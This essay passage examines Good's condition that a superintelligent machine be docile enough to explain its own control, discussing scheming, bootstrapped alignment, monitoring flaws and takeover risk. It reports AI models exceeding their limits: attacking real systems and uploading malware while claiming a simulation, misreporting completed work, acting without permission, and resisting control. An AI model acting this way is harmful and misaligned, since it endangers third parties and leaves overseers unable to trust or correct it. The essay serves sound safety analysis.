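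Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement counts for less because several of the methods extend recent trends and some use METR's estimate directly. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their main model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. They then kept only the model's runs that matched the new figure, which is reasonable if the model is sound and just had the wrong settings. They have not yet worked out why it failed, so its new dates deserve some caution.

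The forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Good assumed that whoever had the machine would use it to design better ones, but a company can decide to wait. In early December, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarized an Ars Technica report that Anthropic had postponed training its next model and introduced a two-week wait for AI self-improvement.

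## The condition that the machine be docile enough

Good's condition is that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Barrat takes this to mean that people would not find the method by themselves.

The proviso works only if a method of control exists, the machine finds it and reports it truthfully, and people can carry it out. Good's definition makes the machine better than any person at looking for a method, and "docile" implies that it would report the method honestly. He did not discuss whether a method exists or whether people could carry it out. There may be no way for people to control something far cleverer than they are. A docile machine would then have to tell them so, and they would have to decide what to do about a machine that was already running.

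The word "enough" weakens the condition. The machine need not obey every order, as long as it honestly tells people how to keep it under control. That answer is supposed to let them control everything else it does.

### Trusting the advice

Relying on the machine to explain how to control it looks circular, because people would have to trust its advice before they had the control that advice was meant to give them. A machine whose goal was to avoid human control could give advice that sounded as helpful as a docile machine's.

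Good was a Bayesian statistician, who treated probabilities as degrees of belief and revised them as evidence came in. His own methods bring out the difficulty. Suppose people think the machine is 70% likely to be honest, and it proposes a method of control that looks sound. If a dishonest machine would certainly have produced an equally convincing proposal, the proposal is no evidence either way, and the figure stays at 70%. Now suppose that experts can test proposals, and that they would reject nine in ten of those from a dishonest machine and none from an honest one. When a proposal passes, the probability that the machine is honest rises to

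0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1),

or about 96%.

All the gain comes from testing. People can sometimes test an answer they could never have found, as when mathematicians check someone else's proof. But advice on control includes predictions about how a machine will behave in situations nobody has tried, which are much harder to check.

Good's sentence could still be true. A machine could be docile and give good advice without anyone being able to know it. People would then have made their last necessary invention, but relying on it would be a gamble.

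### Starting with a weaker machine

The best way out of the circle is to begin with a machine that people can still check, and to use it to help secure a slightly stronger one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how this might work. Researchers first build an "Agent 0" and confirm that it is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps them study how to *align* Agent 1, which means making it pursue the aims its makers or users intend, and estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, Agent 1 joins the work on Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence, so the advice on controlling Good's machine would come from the machine one step below it.

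No earlier agent can vouch for Agent 0, so people have to establish its honesty for themselves. If they get this wrong, Agent 0 could sabotage the research on every agent after it.

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on what could go wrong even if no agent is scheming. Nobody can safely put a powerful agent where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, judge how much each one shows, and combine the results. Suppose each of five tests would miss a scheming agent one time in ten. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it one time in 100,000, but if they share a flaw, all five could miss it one time in ten. Shared flaws are more likely when copies of one AI model do much of the research. And because developers train models to win human approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers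 don't notice.

In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that an aether carried light waves, and the field gave up the idea after further experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. But people might discover a mistake about a dangerous agent only after they had released the agent.

The steps also have to be small, and people need time between them to do the checking, which a fast takeoff might not allow. But smaller steps mean more steps, and each one adds risk. If each of ten steps carries an independent 5% chance of wrongly declaring an agent safe, the chance of avoiding that mistake in all ten is about 60%.

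### Aims and docility

Good also put the condition in terms of the machines' aims. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion would lead either to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

A machine can have that aim without being docile. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, machines ordered to serve and obey people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of human life and lobotomize those who resist. A machine that sincerely wanted to serve people might also not tell them how to control it, because it expected them to misuse that control. A docile machine would accept correction, but it might have no concern for people and could work as willingly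 for a dictator as for anyone else.

Docility does have one advantage over relying on the machine's aim alone, which is that people don't have to get the aim right the first time because they can still change it.

Muehlhauser's timeline also includes two later statements by Good. In 1970 he argued that being ready to switch off the power would not be enough, because the machine could influence who was in charge of the switch. He thought people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. In 1982 he extended to ethics the idea that the machine could tell people what they needed to know. Philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, so he would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers. Its answers about ethics would be harder to trust than its advice on control, because philosophers do not agree on how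 to test an answer in ethics.

By 1998 Good was much gloomier. In a biographical note he wrote that year for an award from the IEEE Computer Society, he said in the third person that he "now suspects" the word "survival" in the opening sentence of the 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud, but Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant.

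The short passage does not mention docility, and Good blamed competition between countries rather than any technical obstacle. But a country that fears falling behind will be reluctant to take the time to check each machine before it builds the next. Competition could therefore keep the proviso from being met even if a docile machine is technically possible.

### Vinge's objection

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge objected that Good's machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

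Good could reply that rabbits did not design people or choose what people want. Later in the essay, Vinge allowed that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon". Good could also reply that he never required a tool. Patients get honest advice from doctors, who are not their tools, and Good expected people to fear and respect the machines and perhaps to love them. This second reply is weaker because Good's condition requires the machine to tell people how to keep it under control, and patients do not ask that of doctors.

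Vinge also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less able than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. This holds only if docility makes a machine less competitive, and customers have reasons to want docility. MacAskill and Moorhouse, at the research group Forethought, assume in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that users will prefer honest and reliable models, so they expect an open market to favour such models. But users can reward only the honesty they can detect, and armies may not want the same things as customers.

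### Using AI for alignment research

AI companies have since turned something like the proviso into a research plan. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, which planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align superintelligence. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the problem within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.

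Under this plan, people would get advice from a machine of about human level, whereas Good would have asked one far above it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why this should be easier. Following Leike, he uses "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) to mean AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence and may be easier, so people who could never align a superintelligence by themselves might still do it with an MVP's help.

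Carlsmith had already argued in *AI for AI safety*, the previous essay in the series, that people should use the most advanced AI for safety work. If AI speeds up the development of stronger AI while slow and scarce humans do all the safety work, he expects the humans to run out of time unless developers hold back.

He thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, if they can evaluate the results, deal with scheming, and put in enough time and money. He is most hopeful about experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating experiments in other sciences. He is less hopeful about work that rests on argument alone, but thinks automated experimenters could help improve the methods for checking it. But he doubts that AI assistance could enable average online gig workers to judge new research in string theory, and human experts might be no better able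 to judge a superintelligence's theories.

Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about the experiments. Someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and what the result means, and a reviewer can easily miss an error in those decisions. The disagreement is largely about how much the final verdict on a machine's safety depends on such judgements.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if the plan worked, people could not leave all their other problems to an aligned superintelligence. Some problems can wait for it. For example, there is little point in investing heavily in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster. Other problems arise too early for it to solve. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company, and would then control the later superintelligence as well. Good wrote that the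 machine must tell "us" how to control it, without saying who "us" is. After such a takeover, the machine could satisfy his proviso perfectly while most people had no say in what it did.

Some opportunities also disappear once the machine exists. The United States and China might agree in advance that whoever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits, because each would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power than a 20% chance of all of it. Afterwards the winner would no longer have that reason to share, even if it had a docile machine that could draft an excellent treaty.

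The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is far more pessimistic. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction, because such a machine would very likely pursue the wrong goals. MIRI wants an aggressive policy response.

One of its arguments concerns the plan to begin with weaker machines. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within a year. If AI passes through the human level in alignment research as quickly, people will have hardly any time with a machine that is good enough to help and weak enough to check. But Go has a clear winner and a program can practise against itself, whereas alignment research has no comparably clear measure of success. MIRI also expects weak AI to be superhuman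 at some tasks and subhuman at others, which might lengthen the period in which it can help.

### How docile the models of 2026 are

Current models fall short of the honesty and restraint that Agent 0 would need. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

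Anthropic had said in July that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now revised that explanation. Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, but other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, were much more likely to read it as real. Stronger hints that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Good's proviso likewise relies on what a machine tells people about itself, in that case how to control it.

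Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise, so the incidents were not a revolt. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. This is an improvement, although the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which was true this time. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe.

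The misconfiguration does not explain all the unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took such actions again. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards in all these cases, so ordinary users are less likely to see this behaviour.

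OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission. Greater ability does not automatically make a model more docile. But OpenAI noticed the decline and cancelled the launch, so competition does not always favour the less restrained machine, contrary to Vinge's fear.

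*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that the two companies' unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is hard to tell how often the models misbehave or how badly.

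Mills adds that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect, so none of them is the machine Good described. Their failures do not rule out a docile machine of that kind, and the lower rates in Anthropic's newer models suggest that training can help. But it would be harder to tell whether training had worked on a stronger machine. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". In the earlier calculation, experts rejected nine in ten of a dishonest machine's proposals. If they could reject only one in ten, a proposal that passed would raise the probability that the machine is honest from 70% to just 72%.
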